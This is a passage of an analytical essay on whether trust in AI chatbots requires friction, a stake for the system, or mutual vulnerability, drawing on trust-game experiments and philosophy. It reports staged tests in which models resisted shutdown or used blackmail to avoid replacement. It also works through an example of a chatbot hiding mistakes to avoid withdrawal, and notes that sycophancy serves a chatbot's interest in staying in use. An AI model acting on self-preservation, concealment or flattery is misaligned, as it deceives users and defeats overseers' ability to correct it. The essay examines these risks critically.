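These results show that friction can improve what a system does. A chatbot that asks whether the patient takes herbal remedies is likely to give her a better answer than one that assumes she doesn't. Asking makes the chatbot more trustworthy, but it doesn't help her tell its good answers from its bad ones. Because the customers were simulated, the experiments couldn't measure whether people's trust became better justified.

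*Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI* (Malaguti, Karran and colleagues, 2025), a study with human participants presented in 2024, compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that added a summary or a form, and with a group that had no AI. The added friction did not significantly improve people's performance or how useful they found the chatbot. Trust and confidence were somewhat higher with AI than without it, but not significantly so.

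The study is evidence against large benefits from these two kinds of friction, but it doesn't rule out small ones. Average trust is also the wrong measure for the claim. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets two wrong. Someone who accepts all ten answers trusts it more than someone who rejects only the two wrong ones, but the second person's trust is better founded. An experiment would have to measure trust in right and wrong answers separately to show whether friction helps.

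Shao and colleagues studied friction in 249,834 ordinary conversations that people had with Claude on its website in April and May 2026. Anthropic provided the data and an automated analysis tool. The study counted anything that slowed a user's progress as friction, including vague requests, misunderstandings and false answers, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those cases, the user's vagueness and the model's misinterpretation made each other worse. Designers had chosen hardly any of this friction, so the study shows what people do when something goes wrong rather than when a company slows them down on purpose.

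In 78.7% of conversations with friction, people took active steps such as correcting the model or supplying missing information. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning 81.5% of the time. People also took more care when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

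But a language model classified which outcomes were productive, and Shao and colleagues had tested its instructions for each measure on only ten conversations, revising them until its labels matched their own. They also didn't check whether users ended up with true beliefs. If a user challenges a correct answer and a sycophantic model then agrees with the user, the conversation may look like a successful clarification. The 81.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that arguing with a chatbot leads people to trust it when they should.

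Prompts to check a chatbot's answers are more likely to help if they appear where the chatbot is likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about medicines, of which ten are wrong, and patients will tolerate 50 prompts to call a pharmacist. If the prompts appear at random, there is a less than even chance that they will flag even one wrong answer. Suppose instead that the developer attaches them to the 50 answers most likely to be wrong, and these include eight of the ten errors. Patients will then catch those eight with the same number of calls. They will also have good reason to be more confident in the other 950 answers, of which only two are wrong.

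## The view that the system must have something to lose

A pharmacist who gives a patient dangerous advice may lie awake worrying about her and may lose his licence. On the view that an AI system must have something to lose, she can't trust a chatbot as she trusts him, because nothing that happens to her matters to it. Making the company pay for her injury wouldn't meet this requirement, because the system itself would still have nothing to lose.

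The political scientist Russell Hardin gave the best-known account of trust that depends on what the other party wants. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that I trust you when I think you have reason to treat my interests as partly your own, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, since your interest contains mine. A pharmacist who hopes to keep a patient's business has a reason to get her tablets right, even if he doesn't much like her.

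On Hardin's account, the other party must have something to lose, and the relationship must be worth more to them than letting you down would be. A swindler may have a great deal to lose, but his interests conflict with his victim's. If the pharmacist expects to earn 30 a year from the patient for 20 years, he would be foolish to risk that by cheating her out of 50. But if he is retiring next month, the same calculation gives him little reason to be honest.

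The philosopher John Haugeland made a more basic complaint in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979): "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was writing about understanding, not trust, and thought that only a being that cares about who it is can really understand a story about guilt or self-respect. Language models can now discuss such stories fluently, and people disagree about whether they understand them. But even a chatbot that understood that two medicines could damage the patient's kidneys might not care whether they did.

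### How groups correct their members

A 2026 essay makes a more elaborate case for the view, which its author presents as a hypothesis. The author notes that people trust each other although nobody can look inside another person's mind. Looking inside an AI model wouldn't settle whether to trust it either, because although researchers can learn something by finding a hidden goal, if they find none they may have missed one. The author infers that something other than inspection must make trust between people possible.

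The author's answer is that groups correct their members. Human beings evolved in conditions where survival depended on other people, and according to a leading evolutionary account, this left them with painful feelings about harming others or being shut out. Guilt hurts before people have calculated the possible consequences for themselves. These feelings make people react when somebody breaks a norm, and the reactions push the group back towards it, though the feelings don't make people behave well or judge correctly. People still commit massacres, but others denounce and remember the massacres afterwards, which the author counts as the group repairing itself.

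Memory helps too, because people tend to give one betrayal more weight than a long history of honesty, though they will forgive a capable person a single failure of skill. They also tell others about betrayals, so strangers may already have heard about a cheat.

Most of this happens without words, since people often feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. The author infers that engineers can't train a model to have the same mechanism, because training uses only what people have written down. Engineers can't test for it either, because nobody has written down what to look for. Written rules work in companies and courts because the people who apply them still feel uneasy when the rules don't cover a case. A model has only the rules, so it has no such unease to counter its trained behaviour when that behaviour goes wrong.

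If a distinction is unwritten, it doesn't seem to follow that a model can't be trained to make it. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and a rater can mark down a reply that makes her uneasy without being able to say why. From such ratings, a model might learn distinctions that nobody has put into words, much as it learns grammatical rules that most speakers can't state. Ratings may be a poor guide to conscience, since raters also like flattery, but researchers would need experiments to find out how poor.

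The claim about testing would also rule out assessing a pharmacist's conscience, since there is no written standard for it. Yet his colleagues can notice whether he admits his own mistakes and objects to other people's. Testers could look for the same behaviour in a model, in situations unlike those in its training.

If correction is spread across a group, it isn't obvious that every member must feel it. Pharmacists and journalists can object to a chatbot's bad advice whether or not the chatbot minds. The author accepts that people now correct AI systems from outside, but worries about a time when the systems take over their own design and people lose control of which ones survive. That worry is serious, but it requires the system to have a stake only where outside correction has failed.

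### Paying to punish cheats

The essay's main experimental evidence is a 2002 study by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. They used a game in which a group does well if everyone contributes, but each player does better by contributing nothing. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* gives a simple version. Six players receive $10 each and may pay it into a common pool, which the experimenter triples and divides equally among all six. If all six pay in, each ends up with $30. A player who keeps his $10 while the others pay in ends up with $35, because each dollar paid in returns only 50 cents to the player who paid it.

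Fehr and Gächter put players in groups of four and gave each of them 20 money units per round. In six of the twelve rounds, a player could give up one unit to take three away from somebody who had contributed little (Macmillan, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*). The experimenters formed new groups each round so that nobody met the same player twice. If a punished player behaved better afterwards, this benefited the players in later groups but not the punisher.

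Sigmund summarises the results of this experiment together with another by the same researchers. On average, players contributed slightly more than half of their money when they couldn't punish, and close to 60% when they could. As they kept playing, contributions fell without punishment and rose quickly to almost 100% with it. But punishing was expensive, and average income was usually lower in the rounds that allowed it.

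Self-interest doesn't explain why anyone punished. Elster (2005), in *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, points out that the players were anonymous and never met again, so punishing couldn't earn them a reputation. A rational, selfish player would have contributed nothing and punished nobody. Fehr and Gächter concluded that players punished because cheats made them angry.

This supports the idea that people's feelings can hold a group to its norms, but it is mixed evidence for the view that an AI system needs a stake. Players who contributed more to avoid punishment were protecting money they could lose, and a program that only maximised its winnings would have done the same. In the six-player version, keeping the $10 is worth $5 more than contributing it, so an expected fine of more than $5 would make the program contribute, even if it felt nothing. The punishers gave up money and got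 nothing back, which someone who thought only of what they had to lose would not have done. An engineer could also program a system to penalise cheats without giving it anything to lose.

Correction that is felt can also be unfair. In another of Fehr's experiments, which Elster discusses, onlookers took about 10 points from a player who defected when their partner cooperated, but very little from one whose partner also defected. The players chose at the same time, so neither could have known what the other would do, and the onlookers were partly punishing defectors for the bad luck of having a cooperative partner.

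### Reward and the preference to keep running

Many AI models already go through something that looks like gain and loss. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One could argue that this gives the model a stake, because pain and natural selection shaped our ancestors in a similar way. If selection could turn past failures into an aversion to harming others, perhaps training can too.

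The essayist disagrees, defining a stake as a cost that somebody feels and that arises where survival depends on social ties, whereas a reward is a number that engineers designed. The difference in origin isn't persuasive on its own. If two systems were now identical, it would be odd for only one to have a stake because of its history.

A better objection is that the training that shaped the answer is over by the time the patient asks about her tablets, so the model loses nothing in that conversation if the answer harms her. Rewards during training may explain why the model is careful, just as a pharmacist's schooling explains some of his care, but they don't give it anything to lose now.

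A chatbot trained to prefer to keep operating would come closer to having something to lose. Suppose the company that trained it told it that it would be withdrawn if more than 1% of its answers about medicines were wrong. If it then checked its answers more carefully, the prospect of withdrawal would be affecting its behaviour as the fear of losing his licence affects the pharmacist's. Whether the chatbot would have a stake depends on whether a stake must be felt or only has to affect behaviour in this way. That question matters to whether withdrawing the chatbot could wrong it, but it matters less to the patient, who gets the same careful answer either way.

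In practice, it is also hard to say what would bear the loss. DeBardeleben notes that most AI systems in use have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that a language model often keeps nothing from one call to the next unless developers build continuity around it. If the company withdrew the chatbot next month, the conversation in which it misled the patient would have ended long before.

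A preference to keep operating also would not make a chatbot encapsulate the patient's interests in Hardin's sense. A chatbot stays in operation by pleasing its users and the company that owns it. Flattery made people more willing to return in the sycophancy experiments, so a chatbot that wanted to keep operating would have a reason to flatter.

### A motive to hide mistakes

The main objection to giving AI systems something to lose is DeBardeleben's worry that an agent keen to keep its authority might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. The essay also argues that a drive to survive becomes a motive for deception whenever the system's survival conflicts with other people's interests. In staged tests, some models have interfered with shutdown or used blackmail to avoid replacement, though researchers disagree about whether this reflects anything like a wish to survive.

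A system with something to lose could have a motive to hide its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot discovers that it has given patients wrong advice, and that it counts being withdrawn as a loss of 100. If it reports the mistake, there is a 30% chance that the company will withdraw it, for an expected loss of 30. If it hides the mistake, there is a 20% chance that somebody will find out and withdraw it, for an expected loss of 20, so it does better by hiding the mistake. A chatbot with nothing to lose has no such reason to hide the mistake, though it also has no reason of its own to report it.

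The company could make honesty the chatbot's better option by discovering more than 30% of hidden mistakes. It could also withdraw the chatbot after only 10% of the mistakes it reports, which would reduce the expected loss from reporting a mistake to 10. But the chatbot would then have less reason to avoid mistakes, because its best option after making one would have an expected loss of 10 instead of 20. DeBardeleben says that fear of consequences can deter an AI system only if people can impose sanctions reliably and without giving it new reasons to evade control, which he regards as a demanding condition.

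Pharmacists hide mistakes too, so the objection doesn't show that stakes never help. A pharmacist who fears losing his licence may alter a record, but his colleagues can often check it, and he usually cares about his patients too. A system given only the fear would lack that concern, and it would be harder to watch if it worked much faster than people can read.

Threats can even make people less cooperative. Elster describes an experiment by Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor could send up to 10 units to a trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could also threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than the investor had asked for. Trustees returned most when investors could have threatened a fine but chose not to, less when no fine was possible, and least when investors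 threatened a fine.

The fine was too small to deter a selfish trustee. A trustee who held 30 units and was asked to return 15 would keep 26 by returning nothing and paying the fine, but only 15 by complying. The threat may also have discouraged trustees who would have cooperated willingly, although investors who made threats may have differed from the others in how much they demanded. Elster suggests that trusting someone means not taking precautions against them when precautions might be justified, and the trustees seem to have responded to being trusted in this sense. Finding out whether language models respond the same way would require a separate experiment.

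### Property, bodies and selection

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that sufficiently advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argue, people and powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with ours are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack because it can't count on the other's restraint. If the two sides could trade, both would have something to lose by fighting.

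Suppose a system could gain 50 by seizing resources, after which nobody would deal with it again, or earn 10 a year under contract. If it expects eight years of trade, worth 80, it does better to trade. If it expects only four years, worth 40, or becomes powerful enough to seize 100, it does better to seize the resources. Salib and Goldstein would therefore have to show that trade would remain more valuable than seizure as systems became more capable. They would also have to show that a system could believe people's promises, since a legislature that grants property rights can take them away.

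Such a scheme would also need a clear rule for who owns the property when a company runs thousands of copies of a model and replaces the model within months. A chatbot that kept its contracts out of self-interest would give the patient good advice only if her contract rewarded good advice and somebody could tell whether the advice was good.

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio instead propose building robots with bodies that they have to keep in working order, much as living things regulate their temperature and energy. A robot made of soft materials full of sensors could detect damage to itself and act to limit it. Events would then be good or bad for the robot, and Man and Damasio think it might develop something like feelings.

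To support the view about trust, Man and Damasio would have to show that such a robot cares about its condition and doesn't merely control it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, but nobody thinks it cares about the temperature. A robot that did care about its own body might still not care about the patient's. Man and Damasio suggest adding empathy, so that other people's feelings would affect the robot's own. The robot would then be trustworthy mainly because of its empathy, and they would have to show that the empathy lasts when the robot's needs conflict with the patient's.

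The essay's author doubts that anyone can design the right kind of stake, but thinks one might develop through selection. For that, the system would need some orientation towards its own survival, and its survival would have to depend on its relation to people. The author thinks the first condition without the second would make matters worse, and that even both together would guarantee nothing.

Research on human punishment gives further reason for caution, since a population won't necessarily develop punishers just because its members have something to lose. Sigmund explains that a few punishers in a population of cheats would have to punish almost everybody, which would leave them too badly off to survive. In a population of punishers, individuals who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do slightly better, so punishers can gradually disappear until cheats return. Theorists have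 found conditions that avoid this, such as allowing individuals to opt out of the joint effort.

Selection could also produce systems that only imitate the desired motive. Elster notes that selfish players will behave like altruists when the rules of a game reward it. Engineers would have to show that a system selected for its good relations with people would maintain those relations once it no longer needed people to survive.

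### Judges and other disinterested advisers

People often want an adviser who has nothing to gain or lose. A judge should step aside if she owns shares in a company whose case she is hearing, and many countries protect judges' pay and tenure so that they don't have to fear the government. The patient might likewise prefer a chatbot that gains nothing from her purchases to a pharmacist who earns a commission on the second medicine.

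Defenders of the view can reply that a judge has no stake in who wins but does have one in judging well. She would be ashamed of a careless ruling, and a higher court might overturn it. The essay similarly argues that a lack of self-interest doesn't produce fairness. A system with no stake can as easily be unfair as fair, depending on its training, and one fair answer doesn't guarantee another. Its makers also have interests of their own, including profit and avoiding lawsuits, which may affect what they leave out of its training data.

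The reply shows that an adviser with no stake can still be biased, but it doesn't show that a fair adviser needs a stake. If careful training and independent tests could make a chatbot reliably even-handed about medicines, it wouldn't matter that different training would have made it biased, just as it doesn't matter that a fair judge might have turned out biased with a different upbringing.

Caring about the work, like fear of losing a licence, probably matters most in situations nobody foresaw. But even a conscientious pharmacist may give in when his employer tells him to recommend a profitable supplement, because he is afraid of losing his job. A chatbot has no job to lose, but the employer could have it retrained to recommend the supplement.

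## The view that trust requires mutual vulnerability

The view that trust requires mutual vulnerability holds that a patient can trust a pharmacist only if both have something to lose and their risks are linked. A pharmacist with a great deal to lose doesn't meet this condition if none of it depends on the patient. A chatbot also fails it, on this view, because the person using it bears all the risk.

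Defenders of this view disagree about what makes vulnerability mutual. Some mean that both parties face the same risk. Others mean that each can hurt the other, or that both are mortal creatures with needs. These conditions don't always occur together. Two strangers on a sinking ferry face the same risk but may have no way to hurt each other, while two business rivals may be able to ruin each other without sharing any risk.

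### Sailors in the same boat

*Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction* (Daus 2021) gives the fullest defence of the condition that both parties face the same risk. Its main example is the crew of a small sailing boat in a storm, who may all drown if it sinks. Two parties who are both fragile aren't mutually vulnerable if they face separate risks, as when somebody in a war zone fears enemy fire and somebody in a peaceful country fears traffic.

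The two parties can have different things to lose. If a treatment fails, the patient may lose her health and the doctor may lose his reputation or face a malpractice suit. Both are vulnerable to the treatment's failure, which is enough for Daus. Similarly, the failure of a joint research project could damage both colleagues' careers.

If you and I are vulnerable to the same risk, I can't endanger you without endangering myself, so you can expect me not to do it on purpose. Daus thinks this also makes people more tolerant of each other. If a researcher's co-author misses the deadline for a draft, she needn't worry much, because he too will suffer if the project fails. She can therefore let him work in his own way. Daus calls this freedom relational autonomy, and it resembles the discretion that Baier thinks we give to people we trust.

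Mutual vulnerability protects people from deliberate harm better than from neglect. Suppose a sailor on night watch would gain 5 from a nap, and counts his own death as a loss of 10,000. If the nap raises the chance of sinking by 1 in 1,000, his expected loss is 10, so he stays awake. If it raises the chance by only 1 in 10,000, his expected loss is 1, so he sleeps. But if there are six people aboard, including him, and each values their life as he does, their total expected loss is 6, which is more than he gains. Being in the boat gives him a reason to consider the danger to himself but not to the other five, and it doesn't make him a good navigator.

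A chatbot doesn't face the patient's risk, because it has no body to damage. If it wrongly tells her that two medicines are safe together, she may lose a kidney, while many copies of it will go on answering other people's questions. Even a system that would perish with its user might not be vulnerable in the sense this view requires. A compass sinks with the boat, but sailors don't trust it more for that, because a compass has nothing to lose. The company may lose money and customers if the patient comes to harm, which puts it in roughly the position Daus gives the doctor. A company director who checks his own prescriptions with the chatbot is closer to the position of sailors on the same boat, since he faces the same kind of risk as the patient.

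### Hobbes's covenants and Arendt's promises

Daus finds the same mechanism in *Leviathan* (1651), where the philosopher Thomas Hobbes describes a state of nature without government. Everyone needs food and shelter but must compete for them, so one person's loss may be another's gain. If two people agree that each will do something for the other later, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. It binds them once a common power, the sovereign, can force both to perform. Daus interprets the sovereign as making the promisor also vulnerable to the promise's failure, since the recipient would lose the promised benefit and the promisor would be punished.

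But then the punishment creates the shared risk. A buyer who has already received his grain will pay for it if the fine he expects for defaulting is more than the price. Whether liability deters a company depends on the same calculation, so mutual vulnerability here seems to be the same thing as accountability. This is also true of the doctor's fear of a malpractice suit, and of tort law, which Daus also interprets as making the wrongdoer vulnerable to the wrong. The boat is different, because the sea would drown a negligent sailor whether or not anyone held him responsible.

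A defender of the mutual vulnerability view can reply that accountability is one way of making vulnerability mutual. That may be true, but anyone who already wanted the company to be liable could accept it without changing their mind.

Daus draws a better reply from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought people could bind themselves without an all-powerful ruler. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she argued that we couldn't keep our identities without being bound to fulfil our promises, since other people confirm that the person who made the promise is the one who keeps it. Daus concludes that someone who breaks a promise loses something even if nobody punishes her. He extends the idea to shared things such as buses and bridges, whose failure would hurt everyone who depends on them. He also suggests that racial segregation of such facilities has contributed to social distrust in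 the United States and South Africa, but he offers no evidence for this.

Arendt's version puts the promiser's identity at risk, so it is more than a form of accountability, but it protects people less. Someone who breaks a promise in secret may keep their reputation, and someone who has never thought of themselves as reliable has little to lose. A chatbot can write "I promise", but its promise offers even less protection, because the company may replace its model before the promise is due, and it is hard to say whose identity would suffer if the new model did not keep it.

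### A game with one exposed player

Fehr and Rockenbach added fines to a game that economists use to study trust. In the basic version, only the sender can lose money. Suppose she has 10 and can keep it or pass it to a stranger. The experimenter triples what she passes, so the stranger gets 30 and can return 15 or nothing. She ends up with 15 if he returns it and nothing if he doesn't. If she cares only about money, she should pass the 10 only if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to return the 15, because two-thirds of 15 is 10. If he cares only about money, he will keep the 30.

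Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran a more flexible version in which senders could pass any part of their $10 and receivers could return any part of what they got. Each receiver also had $10. The players were anonymous and played once, which ruled out reputation and punishment as reasons to return money. EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of the 32 senders passed something. The average was $5.16, and five senders passed all $10.

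Receivers varied widely in how much they returned. Of the 28 whose senders passed more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 (11 according to *Reciprocal Motives*) returned more than the sender had passed. On average, senders got back about 50 cents less than they had passed. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that many later experiments also found that senders lose money on average.

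If passing money counts as trust, these players trusted people who had nothing to lose, so mutual vulnerability can't be part of what trust is. But some senders may have been generous rather than trusting, as *Reciprocal Motives* points out. The results better support the claim that mutual vulnerability gives people a reason to behave well, since 12 of the 28 receivers with nothing at stake kept all or nearly all of the money. Even the senders who passed everything got back only $10.20 on average, hardly more than if they had kept their money.

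A deposit would expose the receiver too. Suppose he must hand over *d* before the sender decides, and forfeits it if he returns nothing. He then ends up with 30 − *d* by keeping everything and 15 by sharing, so he does better by sharing if *d* is more than 15. The receivers in Berg and colleagues' experiment had only $10 of their own, so none of them could have afforded a large enough deposit.

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested such a deposit. In their game, the investor could keep 2 units or invest them. An investment grew to 8, which the other player, the allocator, could split equally or keep. A deposit therefore had to exceed 4 to make splitting worthwhile. When allocators put up a large enough deposit, investors generally invested and allocators generally split. Allocators nearly always chose the large deposit when they could, since they also earned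 more when investors invested. When only a small deposit or none was possible, allocators split much less often, and investment fell over the rounds, in some cases to zero.

The large deposit worked equally well when the experimenters imposed it, so its effect didn't depend on what volunteering for it might reveal about the allocator. In early rounds, investors were encouraged when an allocator put up the largest deposit available, even if it was too small to change which choice paid him best. But allocators who put up these small deposits weren't especially likely to share, as investors eventually learned. A company that guarantees its chatbot with a token sum might likewise gain undeserved trust for a while.

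The deposit may not produce trust, however, if trusting people means forgoing precautions against them, as Elster suggests. With a deposit above 15, the sender can count on the receiver's greed and hardly needs to trust him.

Information about other people's behaviour may also help. Berg and colleagues gave 28 new pairs a report on what the first 32 pairs had done. Senders passed only slightly more than those in the first group, but receivers returned more, so the average sender gained $1.10 instead of losing 50 cents. The evidence for this change is fairly weak, but it happened without anyone putting up a deposit.

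### When each can hurt the other

On another version of the view, trust requires that each party can hurt the other, as friends can by lying, gossiping or drifting away. Nienaber, Hofeditz and Romeike (2015) studied leaders and followers, found support for this in some working relationships, and advised leaders to show their own vulnerability instead of remaining distant. Daus objects that followers don't share a leader's risk of demotion, so it would be strange if they trusted her more because she told them about it. This seems too quick, because a leader who admits to her staff that her job is in danger gives them something they could use against her, and they may reasonably take this as a sign that she trusts them.

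A patient and her pharmacist can hurt each other. He can give her bad advice, and she can lie about what other medicines she takes and then blame him for the result. It is harder to say how she could hurt a chatbot. *What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025) accepts that mutuality is much harder to establish with AI systems than between people, but advises designers to remember that the system is vulnerable too, because users can deceive, ignore or circumvent it.

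Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, give a reason to doubt that this is the right kind of vulnerability. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car and cyanide is bad for a camel, but what is good for the car depends on what people want it to do, while the camel has needs of its own whether or not anyone wants to ride it. They argue that current chatbots are like the car. They infer that you can't be a chatbot's friend, because a friend cares about the other's good for the other's sake, and a chatbot has no such good.

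The argument for mutual vulnerability is about friendship, but it also applies to trust in a chatbot. If a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its instructions, the chatbot malfunctions, and any resulting harm falls on the company or on other people. There is nothing on the chatbot's side for the user to betray. A chatbot without memory can't hold a lie against the user later, and one with memory does so only in the sense that a file records the lie.

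Even between people, being able to hurt each other isn't sufficient for trust. Two burglars who could each report the other to the police may keep quiet for years without trusting each other. Mutual vulnerability doesn't seem necessary either. Baier pointed out that infants trust their parents long before they can bargain with them or retaliate. A patient can also trust a surgeon to operate on her under anaesthetic, even if the surgeon is flying home the next day and she would have little chance to retaliate.

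Daus draws on Virginia Held's *Feminist Morality* (1993) to answer the case of infants. Held argued that a mother finds satisfaction in her child's happiness and in the health of their relationship. Mother and child are therefore both vulnerable to the end of the relationship, however unequal they are in other ways. Old friends share this vulnerability, which is why one can forget a date without much damage.

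The reply is right that parents are vulnerable, but a nurse who looks after a premature baby for one night, and will never see him again, can be just as trustworthy. Someone can also want a relationship to continue and still be untrustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He would be sorry to lose them, but they wouldn't think him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

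Defenders can relax the condition and require only some vulnerability on each side. The surgeon could lose her reputation and the nurse his job, so both would pass. But a swindler would also pass, because he could go to prison. A condition this weak excludes chatbots but does little to distinguish trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones.

One-sided vulnerability can even make the other party more trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who lend their teenager the car, believing that he may well abuse their trust but hoping that it will make him more responsible in time. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. When it works, it is because the teenager sees what his parents are risking and responds to it. Similarly, a developer could train a chatbot to take more care when a user says she is about to act on its answer. Her vulnerability would then affect what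 the chatbot did, even though the chatbot would not be vulnerable itself.

### Need and mortality

The remaining version of the view focuses more on what kind of creature each party is than on the relationship between them. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns human-like AI, comes from a tradition that regards dependence on care as a normal part of life. It follows the legal theorist Martha Fineman in rejecting the self-sufficient individual of liberal legal theory, on the ground that no such person exists. Everybody can fall ill, needs other people, and will die.

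Writers on therapy draw the most direct conclusion about chatbots. Sweeney, in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, observes that a therapeutic relationship surely requires trust. In *Processed Empathy*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, the clinical psychologist Ciarán O'Driscoll and the computer scientist Martin Dechant argue that chatbots lack mortality. They say that living things care about their existence because they can lose it, and that people feel for each other because they know how fragile life is. "An entity that cannot die cannot care", they write, in the sense that healing requires. A chatbot can work out that someone is sad and find a comforting reply without feeling any sadness.

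This view has some merit. A therapist whose parent has died may understand grief in a way she couldn't have learned from books. Her life is also limited, and she can't give the hour she spends with one patient to anyone else, whereas a chatbot can console many people at once. O'Driscoll and Dechant make a related point about users, who have a finite capacity for care and may have less left for other people if they give it to a chatbot.

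But mortality is a poor guide to who deserves trust. Torturers and con men are mortal, and some con men understand other people's fears extremely well. Many religious believers place their deepest trust in a God who they think can't die. (Christians might answer that God became vulnerable in Jesus, but Jews and Muslims wouldn't.) At most, the argument could show that caring requires mortality and that trusting a therapist requires her to care. The patient with two boxes of tablets could accept both claims and still ask the chatbot about the tablets, because she wants a correct answer and can get sympathy elsewhere.

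Even the claim that only mortal beings can care rests on disputed philosophy. O'Driscoll and Dechant say they draw heavily on Bekkers and Ciaunica's *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which imagines that only one of two machines can stay plugged in. One runs an AI system that says it is conscious and begs to live, and the other keeps alive a premature baby, who can say nothing. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI system and don't think this would harm it. Most people would surely save the baby too, but Bekkers and Ciaunica have an unusual reason. They hold that experience is the basic stuff of reality, and that a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary outward sign of a conscious subject.

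A materialist who thinks the right sort of computation could produce a mind will reject that premise. He might still doubt that today's chatbots feel anything, but he would need a reason beyond their lack of a metabolism.

Shared human vulnerability may be more useful as a reason to protect users than as a test of what they are talking to. *Situating Vulnerability* distinguishes the inherent vulnerability of all human beings from "pathogenic" vulnerability, which is created or worsened by measures meant to help. For example, a lonely man might use a companion chatbot for comfort and end up less able to face other people. O'Driscoll and Dechant also fear this, but they cite early research in which AI companions relieved loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact did. They want interfaces that make clear that the user is talking to a simulation, measures of success based on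 users' contact with other people, and liability for developers whose systems instigate harm. Each of these could make a chatbot safer to rely on, even though none would make it mortal.

### If a system could be hurt

Some philosophers think that AI systems may come to have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them in their own right. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that this is a realistic possibility in the near future, because some systems may be conscious or have robust forms of agency. They didn't claim that any current system has welfare. In 2025 Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare.

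If a chatbot had welfare, a user could hurt it, and the two might be vulnerable to each other. Lott and Hasselberger restrict their argument to existing systems built as tools, while Bekkers and Ciaunica would deny that any system without a living body could be vulnerable in this way. Yet even a chatbot that suffered when people insulted it wouldn't suffer when the patient's kidneys failed, so it wouldn't share her risk. It might also learn to avoid insults by telling people what they want to hear. Its welfare would give her a reason to treat it decently but little reason to believe what it told her about medicines.

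### Robots that admit mistakes

People respond to displays of vulnerability whether or not the vulnerability is real. Daus cites a 2008 study by Siino, Chung and Hinds, which found that people generally liked robots better when the robots disclosed information in emotional language. Martelaro and colleagues (2016) had 61 high-school students do an electronics lesson with a robot, and varied how vulnerable and how expressive it seemed. Students reported more trust in the robot and more companionship with it when it seemed vulnerable. They told it more about themselves when it seemed expressive.

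Other researchers studied how such a robot affects a group. Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2018) had 35 teams of three people work with a robot that made either vulnerable or neutral remarks. At tense moments, people in teams whose robot made vulnerable remarks were more likely to explain their own failures, console a teammate who had made a mistake and laugh together. Traeger and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play 30 rounds of a game with a robot. In some groups, the robot made vulnerable remarks, such as admitting a mistake and adding that robots make them too. People in those groups talked substantially more with each other, and shared the conversation somewhat more equally, than people whose robot made neutral remarks or none.

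These experiments predate today's chatbots, and more recent studies concern warmth and closeness more than admissions of weakness. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025) found that even minimal displays of empathy increased participants' trust. Long-term users with severe social anxiety cared more about emotional connection than accuracy, while people with milder symptoms paid more attention to technical reliability. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. The people most drawn to these displays may therefore be those whom misplaced trust would hurt most. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that the conversational form itself produces trust, which can hide a system's errors and uncertainty.

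Lott and Hasselberger use an example to show why expressing vulnerability is different from being vulnerable. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that speaks as though it were deeply miserable so that therapists can practise responding to suffering. What is good or bad for the miserable character is different from what is good or bad for the software. If a trainee says something cruel and the character despairs, the software is working as intended. An engineer who wanted to improve Lamentbot might make it sound more wretched. Similarly, a robot can say it is worried about letting the team down even though nothing will happen to it if it does.

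A robot's admission of error can still be informative if true, but a warning light could give its teammates the same information. The sorrowful tone is easy to produce, like the compassion and guilt that Masotti discusses. In the experiment with students, trust rose when researchers changed the robot's display of vulnerability, with no sign that the robot had become better at its job. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the extra trust wasn't warranted.

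Trust between the human teammates is different. When a player admits a mistake because the robot did so first, she risks looking foolish, and the others could mock her. The robot's remark may have been empty, but it prompted people who could hurt each other to take a real risk, and those who responded kindly gave her some evidence that she could trust them.

People may also confide in machines because the vulnerability isn't mutual. Jiang (2024), in *Self-Disclosure to AI*, discusses BlabDroid, a project by the artist Alexander Reben in which small, simple robots got people to reveal secrets by asking them questions, often more successfully than a person could. Jiang thinks that human trust rests on mutual understanding and shared vulnerability, and that AI offers only a semblance of intimacy. A robot is easy to talk to because it can't be shocked, but the company behind a chatbot may store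 and analyse what people tell it. A user who feels safer than she would with a friend may therefore be more exposed, and she lacks the protection friends often have of knowing each other's secrets.

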